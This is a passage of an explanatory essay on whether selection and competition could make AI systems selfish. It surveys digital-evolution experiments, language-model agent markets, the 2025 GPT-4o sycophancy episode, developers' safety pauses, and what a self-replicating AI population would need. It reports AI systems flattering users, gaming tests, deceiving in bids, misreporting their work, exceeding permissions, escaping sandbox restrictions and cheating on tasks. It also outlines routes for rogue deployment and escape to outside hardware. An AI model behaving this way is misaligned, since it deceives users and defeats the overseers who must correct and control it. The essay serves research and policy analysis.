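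Boudry denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth benefits from wings that mimic something else because the genes for the pattern leave more copies. He argues that a released model gains nothing from deception, since its future spread does not depend on whether its deceptions succeed. In his view, it only reproduces the appearance of deception from human writing, as it might profess love in a romantic story. He adds that a language model has no drives of its own and will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

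His distinction between real and apparent goals is useful, but the claim that nothing depends on a model's success is too sweeping. If misleading answers earn a higher reward, training strengthens the weights that produce them. If a model conceals a fault from its testers, the company may release it and make thousands of copies instead of retraining it. Developers do retrain models they catch misbehaving, as Boudry emphasizes, and this selects against the deception they can detect. Müller and colleagues' argument also holds if the goals are only apparent, since an agent that tricked an administrator into giving it a password would have the password either way.

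### What both sides accept

By the end of the exchange, the two sides agree that Lewontin's conditions alone do not make AI selfish, that people's control over copying is the crucial difference, and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Both also reject human-level intelligence as the threshold that matters. They still disagree about how close AI is to escaping control and how bad that would be.

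To show how close the ecosystem scenario may be, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution, but say it makes a transition to that scenario possible. They had also asked in April whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified every route, and expects the routes to feral AI to be just as hard to predict.

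His estimates of how much blind selection it would take to produce selfish drives range from thousands of generations to millions. How reassuring that is depends on what evolves. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 8.4 hours per agent, a thousand generations would take almost a year and a million would take more than 950 years. A prompt with a short test takes roughly five minutes, so a thousand generations would take three and a half days and a million would take nine and a half years. But no one has shown that a population could keep evolving at the faster pace while also finding its own computers to run on.

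In another letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh complain that regulators can't tell when a system has moved from one scenario towards the other. They propose checking five things: whether the system can copy itself without help, whether changes to its code or memory persist, how new variants arise, what pressures select among them, and what outside tools and computers it can access. According to its published description, the Darwin Gödel Machine has lasting changes, a rich source of variants and strong selection, but it creates new agents only within its researchers' procedure. Both sides could accept this description and still disagree about how worrying it is.

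If AI systems escape, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a global disaster, and he thinks docile AI systems will help people hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. By contrast, Szathmáry, quoted by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns of a new major transition in evolution, in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them.

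The history of computer viruses is encouraging, although no virus so far could invent its own methods of attack. The comparison with parasites is weaker, because a parasite that depends on one host species tends to die out with it, but a parasite with many can survive the loss of some. A fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species has probably driven about 90 of them to extinction since the 1970s. A feral AI that needed people to maintain its power supply and replace its chips would be more like a parasite with one host species, and the harm it did to people would limit it. If it could get power and chips in other ways, that limit would disappear.

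## What experiments with evolving programs and robots show

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry base their claim that selfish behaviour is the default in an ecosystem partly on experiments with evolving computer programs. Researchers have run such experiments since about 1990, first with short programs, then with robots, and recently with agents based on language models. In some, the researchers scored every individual and copied the best, as breeders do. In others, they left self-copying programs to compete for a limited amount of computer memory.

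### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, the best-known experiment without a score, in 1990. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes its simulated computer, which had memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, so the memory had room for 750 copies. Copying errors produced mutants, and the system made room by deleting the oldest programs and those that had made the most errors. A program spread if it obtained more processor time and memory for its copies than its neighbours did.

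Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that complex interactions appeared the first time it ran without crashing. A Tierra program jumps to another piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and the search can end inside a neighbouring program. Some mutants lost the instructions for copying but could still run a neighbour's. These parasites were shorter than their hosts, so they took less time to copy. Hosts with different patterns were immune, until parasites evolved that could get round this. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Some programs ran parts of each other's code to their mutual benefit, and cheats evolved that exploited them.

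Tierra supports Müller and his co-authors, because exploitation evolved even though nobody had selected for it and the programs had no intelligence or drives. But cooperation evolved too, and both depended on Ray's design. A program could write only to its own block of memory but could run code in any block. If Ray had also prevented programs from running code in other programs' blocks, these parasites could not have existed.

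Ray also designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutation. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, and Ray thought this would probably stop computer viruses from evolving. He still ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

### Programs that evaded a test

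Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for carrying out certain calculations, so its users set part of the criterion for success. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University used it to study how programs adapt to frequent mutations. He wanted to stop them from also becoming faster at copying themselves. Lehman and colleagues recount what happened:

1. After every mutation, Ofria's system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.
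2. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.
3. Ofria varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Programs then evolved that did the calculations only some of the time. One that did a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster afterwards.
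4. Finally, he tracked copying rates down each line of descent and deleted any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Boudry and Friederich doubted that selection would build up deception without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's experiment is a small counterexample, since programs that evaded his test spread before he understood why. They needed no selfish motive or understanding of the test to do this. But Ofria found the problem because he was also measuring copying rates outside the test, and he then solved it. AI developers can also monitor their systems in use, although the harm an agent does may be much harder to measure than the copying speed of a short program.

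Breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense, with full control over reproduction, can still produce programs that score well without doing what the breeders intended. GenProg, which repairs faulty software, gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as correctly sorted. In another project, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all its rivals. The researchers corrected the tests and eventually got working repairs.

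### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a self-copying program written by a person. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They used a simple programming language with ten instructions, such as "move a pointer" and "copy a byte". In each round, the system joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each joined pair as one program and split it again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal and removed nothing.

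In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds by overwriting the programs they were paired with. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so the random starting material rarely contained a successful self-copier. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation, so they concluded that self-copying arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

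A follow-up from the same Google team weakens that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could recognize a self-copying program before it spread, then compared the original system with generating programs at random.

| How new programs arose | Programs tested for each self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Programs modified one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
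| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Random generation therefore produced a self-copier faster than interaction did, provided that the researchers chose a favourable mixture of bytes. Interaction mattered more for helping self-copiers take over than for producing them, because a self-copier could not spread among programs that were generated separately and could not overwrite each other.

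Whether self-copiers arise from random code also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and a modified version of it. The shortest self-copier they could write took 60 bytes in the original and 25 bytes in the modified version. No self-copiers arose from random code in either version, even after billions of program runs, although ones that the researchers planted often took over.

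The weights of a large language model fill many gigabytes, so nothing similar will assemble itself by chance. An AI system would be more likely to start copying itself by using skills and tools it already had, which random strings lack. The experiments are more informative about how copying spreads once it has started, because they show that something able to copy itself over its neighbours can spread without anyone having set a goal.

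### Robots that shared food and robots that hid it

The biologist Laurent Keller, the roboticist Dario Floreano and their colleagues in Lausanne, Switzerland, used evolving robots to study when animals help each other. In one set of experiments, small wheeled robots searched for food and avoided poison. Red lights marked both, and the robots could tell food from poison only at close range. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. The experimenters rewarded the robots for finding food and avoiding poison, but not for signalling.

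Under conditions meant to favour altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was, for example by lighting up once they reached it. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* reports that groups able to communicate visually did significantly better at this task. When the robots competed, some evolved to light up beside the poison after others had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food. Others kept lighting up at the food but hid their light by driving behind it. Lehman and colleagues learned of this last behaviour from a personal communication and give no figures for it.

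*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes another experiment, in which groups of ten robots had to push objects to a wall. A small object earned one unit of fitness for the robot that pushed it. A large object needed at least two robots to push it and earned one unit for every robot in the group. Large objects were therefore worth ten times as much to the group, but a robot that pushed only small ones kept the fitness they earned and also gained one unit for each large object that others pushed.

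According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, groups of unrelated robots evolved to push small objects, while related robots evolved to push large ones together, at a cost to their individual fitness. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated foraging robots and found that the robots' altruism depended on relatedness, benefit and cost, as the rule predicts.

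*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes another simulation, in which populations of 100 robots evolved for 500 generations. In one part of the study, the robots had no memory, so they could not return favours. When the researchers paired each of these robots with a clone of itself, helping became common. When they paired the robots at random, helping stayed rare in all ten runs, and the best robots at the end helped less often than they would have by accident.

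Copies of an AI model resemble clones, so these results fit Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems would favour each other over people. But the results also depend on the experimenters, who fixed the payoffs, decided which robots met, and bred the winners for hundreds of generations. Nobody has bred commercial AI models in this way.

Cooperation can also survive if it is hard to separate from something an individual needs. In a simulation called Aevol, digital organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. The researchers kept the harm to the helper small until this behaviour evolved, then increased it. Most populations soon lost the behaviour, but some kept it every time the researchers repeated the second stage. In those populations, the genes for helping overlapped with essential genes, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. This modestly supports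 Hendrycks's idea of designing AI systems that cannot work properly unless people are doing well. It also fits his worry that the protection may not last, because a program that can rewrite large parts of its code might separate two functions that small mutations could not.

### Programs bred to fight

The programs that Ray thought unlikely to evolve included those written for Core War, a game from 1984. Players write short programs that share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. Researchers later evolved Core War programs, but most of their methods worked only in small versions of the game. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and Sakana AI, used a language model to mutate the programs, as AlphaEvolve does.

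The researchers set the criterion for selection by splitting a fixed reward among the programs surviving at each moment in a battle, so a program gained both by lasting longer and by eliminating others. In the first experiment, they evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Most of the evolved programs were specialists that did badly against unfamiliar opponents.

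In the second experiment, each new program had to beat the champions of previous rounds. The name "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting just to keep up with their rivals. Over the rounds, the champions did better against human-written programs they had never faced, and one evolved program beat 80% of them. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the champions from different runs became more alike in performance, but not in code. This convergence was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs.

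Because the experiment rewarded programs for destroying rivals, it doesn't show whether competition would make them ruthless without that reward. It does suggest that a language model can reduce the problem Ray described, in which nearly every random change breaks a program. It also gives some reason to doubt Boudry's argument that a variety of selectors will keep AI systems from converging on one type, because lineages that faced different opponents became more similar. But those lineages all had the same scoring rule, whereas Boudry's selectors want different things. Real competitors would also adapt to each other, but the old champions in this experiment never changed, and the programs could run only on the simulated machine.

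### A market of language-model agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on AI agents more directly. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In every round, the agents answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. Each agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The system replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

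The researchers ran two markets. One fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charged them one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote and did not penalize mistakes. At the starting averages, an agent would lose about 215 units a round in the first market and 209 in the second, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the system replaced two agents at random each round.

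| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that worked through the problem used more tokens, and the market removed them. Prompts in that market began to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. No agent could have planned this, because the agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done.

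The neutral condition helps to separate the effects of selection from those of rewriting. Accuracy there rose by 29 points without any selection for it, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. If it was not chance, the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more thorough, and that tendency would belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection for accuracy would then explain only part of the rise in the first market, and selection for short answers in the second market must have overcome the same tendency.

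Pilgrim and colleagues think the agents in the second market resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI, since they made money by giving useless answers. The comparison is fair under his broad definition, but the researchers had designed a market where customers paid for wrong answers, and customers who checked the arithmetic would have stopped buying. The result is most relevant to work that customers rarely check, such as long summaries of documents they have not read. The agents also never traded or communicated with each other, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation or deception between them.

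### Do cooperation and deception spread?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game to study cooperation. In the game, one agent gives up some of its resources so that another receives more. After each round, newcomers replaced the poorer half of the agents and received advice from the richer half. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among agents based on GPT-4o. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase.

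The rules were the same for all three models, so selection alone did not determine the outcome. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly predicts that whether helpful norms emerge will depend on the model's existing tendencies and the wording of its prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition, so the newcomers may have become more or less generous because of how each model turns advice into a strategy, not because generous agents did better.

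A model's response to its surroundings can also look like evolution. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive, even under moderate pressure. When all of them survived but only some could reproduce, the attacks stopped. The agents were not told how to behave, and the paper attributes their behaviour to the model's training data. Masumori and Ikegami found that agents in their simulated world reproduced without being told to, and multiplied exponentially when food was plentiful. Both results show how existing models act in a described situation, but not which traits selection would spread.

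In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents became more deceptive as they bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions based on the results. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of an agent based on the model Qwen rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the study's measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. As with Live-SWE-Agent, each agent revised itself, so this was closer to learning than to natural selection.

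Selection could still spread what such an agent had learned if other people copied its instructions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates this copying among 512 users, who choose a model and a general strategy for their AI assistants. Less successful users imitate more successful ones for 2,000 generations. With moderate selection and some random changes, no single strategy takes over permanently, and the population fluctuates around an equilibrium. In a market like this, a deceptive prompt that won contracts could become common without replacing the honest ones.

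## What competition between developers has selected for

Researchers decided which behaviour earned money in the simulated markets, but in the real market for AI, users, companies and governments decide. Some of their choices since 2025 are on public record. Competition could change how honest the models are and how careful the companies are.

A model's traits can spread for different reasons. People may choose a model because it is useful, and would still choose it if they knew everything about it. They may choose it because it seems useful, and would drop it if they could check its work. Or the model's behaviour may keep it in use whether or not it helps anyone, for instance by making users too attached to stop. This last case, self-propagation, would come closest to what the popular claim about ruthless machines predicts.

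### From a thumbs-up to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' tastes reach the models behind ChatGPT:

1. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the model's answers.
2. OpenAI can turn these clicks into a reward signal, which it combines with others, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules for its models.
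3. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high combined reward more likely.
4. OpenAI tests the new version for ability and safety, and experienced staff try it out.
5. A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI looks at their clicks, preferences and usage.
6. If the results are good, everyone gets it, and their clicks can feed into the next update.

A harmful trait can enter at several points. Users may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, the developer may give their clicks too much weight, or its tests may not measure the trait. The developer may also use users' approval both as a reward in training and as a test before release, so that test is unlikely to catch a fault that users like.

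### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for user approval. If quality counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. If quality counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever quality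 counts for less than two-thirds of the reward, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. By 27 April, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version. It also promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches, even when user trials went well.

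For a few days, then, selection favoured a model that seemed more useful than it was. OpenAI could reverse this quickly because the fault was easy to see and the company controlled every copy.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

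El and Zou had two small models with published weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing messages for each item. GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

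Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, and its verdicts matched human checkers' on 88 of 100 examples. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
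|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour increased too, but stayed below 2%. All this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

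The clearest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. In the version with the 14.0% rise, misleading pitches went from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. Three GPT-4o checks of the original model gave counts from 18 to 26.

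Success and deception did not always rise together. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populism rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The trained models were compared only with models without the extra training, not with models trained on randomly picked messages, so some of the changes may come from the extra training itself and not from the audience's choices.

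El and Zou checked one result with people. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to its win rate with the simulated buyers. But these people only compared descriptions. A customer who bought the watch case would find out what it was made of and could return it or leave a bad review, and American law forbids deceptive selling. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented claims. Developers can also refuse to help. OpenAI rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through its service, though they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

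The experiment is evidence that an audience that cannot check facts can select for falsehood without wanting to, though the effect varies a great deal with the model, the task and the audience. El and Zou studied selection among one model's messages and did not test whether dishonest models would drive honest ones out of a market.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

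Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it, for example for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. But the campaign continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

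These users wanted a model that they found warm, creative and dependable, not the flattering update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) nevertheless describes the model they wanted as still "overly agreeable". The posts don't show whether users were drawn to its warmth or its flattery, and users may not have distinguished between the two.

The campaign kept GPT-4o in use for about six more months, and in that sense raised its fitness. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that users' feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. Some of what users liked about GPT-4o therefore passed to its successors, even though its weights went out of service. OpenAI added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, because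 people had to pay for access and then select it, while its successors were the default.

This is the closest case so far to self-propagation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, much like the charming AI in Hendrycks's examples. But there is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to cause such opposition, and OpenAI was also selecting against part of the trait. Wu notes that the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

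The clearest evidence about users shows selection for seeming useful. In the April trial, real users liked a model that OpenAI soon judged unfit to keep. Selection for actual usefulness is probably more common, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the same click can reward both real and apparent usefulness. The evidence of selection for self-propagation is a single case, in which users' attachment to a model delayed its retirement but did not prevent it. The balance probably differs between tasks. A programmer who runs a model's code soon finds out whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave a job may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

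### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can also change how cautious a company is. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it pledged to pause development if a model became dangerously capable before the company had suitable safeguards. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this policy with a version without that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Other comments from the company were more direct about rivals. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes Anthropic blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

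Hendrycks had predicted that competition would weaken safety measures, and this is good evidence for his prediction because the company itself named competition as a cause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain Anthropic's reasoning that if it paused alone, it would fall behind and less careful developers might take the lead. Anthropic has therefore turned some of its planned safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will adopt only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

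However, the change was smaller than it sounds. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had always thought a pause unlikely, and they note that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular public reports on risk. It also commits Anthropic to try seriously to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, if the cost is similar.

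Companies copy each other's safety policies as well as each other's products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have adopted such policies, and they worry that companies may now copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release on 28 September because of its own test results. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

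Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or easing off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. Customers want an agent that finishes the job, and one that never stops to ask permission may finish more often. Selecting for usefulness can therefore increase a dangerous trait that nobody wanted, the kind of side effect Darwin described in breeding. Misreporting is different because it makes an agent seem more useful without making it so.

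In this case, OpenAI selected against both faults before any customer could reward them. This had some commercial cost, since Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says that OpenAI will still keep the underlying model and train it further. In the terms of the Price equation, this is editing during copying, and its success depends on whether the new training removes the deception or teaches the model to hide it.

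OpenAI's caution also had limits. It had released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found this model more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A dangerous tendency had therefore increased across models that OpenAI released.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped training new models twice in 2026, both times after its agents had broken out of their restrictions. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it suspended training of its most powerful models for two weeks. The Russian magazine Profile reported in August, in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing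 power as the monitored models. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about 20% more work on the same chips.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and other work with its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

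These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will give up time and computing power for safety, at least for a few weeks and after a public failure. They are weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

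### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but nine months later it paused some of its work. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to help develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

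Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

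Amodei said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a six-week pause would use up about half of a developer's three-month lead. Yet Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that the stock market rewards caution, because the shares had been trading for only 11 days, and the company's value had reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. But the rise does count against the idea that competition always makes caution too expensive.

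### What governments have rewarded

Governments have so far rewarded published safety plans more than safe behaviour. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The main US federal measure is an agreement with President Trump under which several companies promised to police themselves. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

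Amodei wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties and to let regulators block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. Such a law would change which traits competition favors. A company that paused under it would not fall behind its American rivals, because they would face the same rule, and a model that failed the tests would gain no customers, however useful it seemed. The law would not apply to foreign developers. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so if every American developer paused for six weeks, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's pause could eliminate it.

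## Whether AI systems could reproduce without human control

Developers can pause, retrain or withdraw a model only while they control its copies. Both sides of the PNAS dispute agreed that AI systems evolving beyond anyone's control would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how close that is. The answer depends on whether AI agents could keep a population of themselves running while people tried to remove it, and on whether that population would change.

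### What a lasting population needs

Such a population would need:

1. the weights of a model, or continuing access to a model that someone else runs
2. computers able to run it
3. money to rent those computers, or a way to use them without paying
4. the ability to keep running while people look for the copies and delete them
5. differences between copies that later copies inherit

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers everything on this list except heritable differences.

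An agent already has access to its model's weights if they are published. The weights of most leading commercial models stay on their developers' servers, so an agent would have to steal them or start unauthorized copies inside the company, which METR calls a rogue deployment. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, discussing a 2026 METR report on this risk, says a model could have an ordinary motive. Training rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is one such means. An agent could therefore start extra copies of itself without caring about its own survival. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

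A developer can shut down a rogue deployment on its own computers once it finds it. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes how an agent could move to outside hardware by renting it or breaking into it. The developer could then no longer switch the agent off, and the people paying for the hardware might not know the agent was there.

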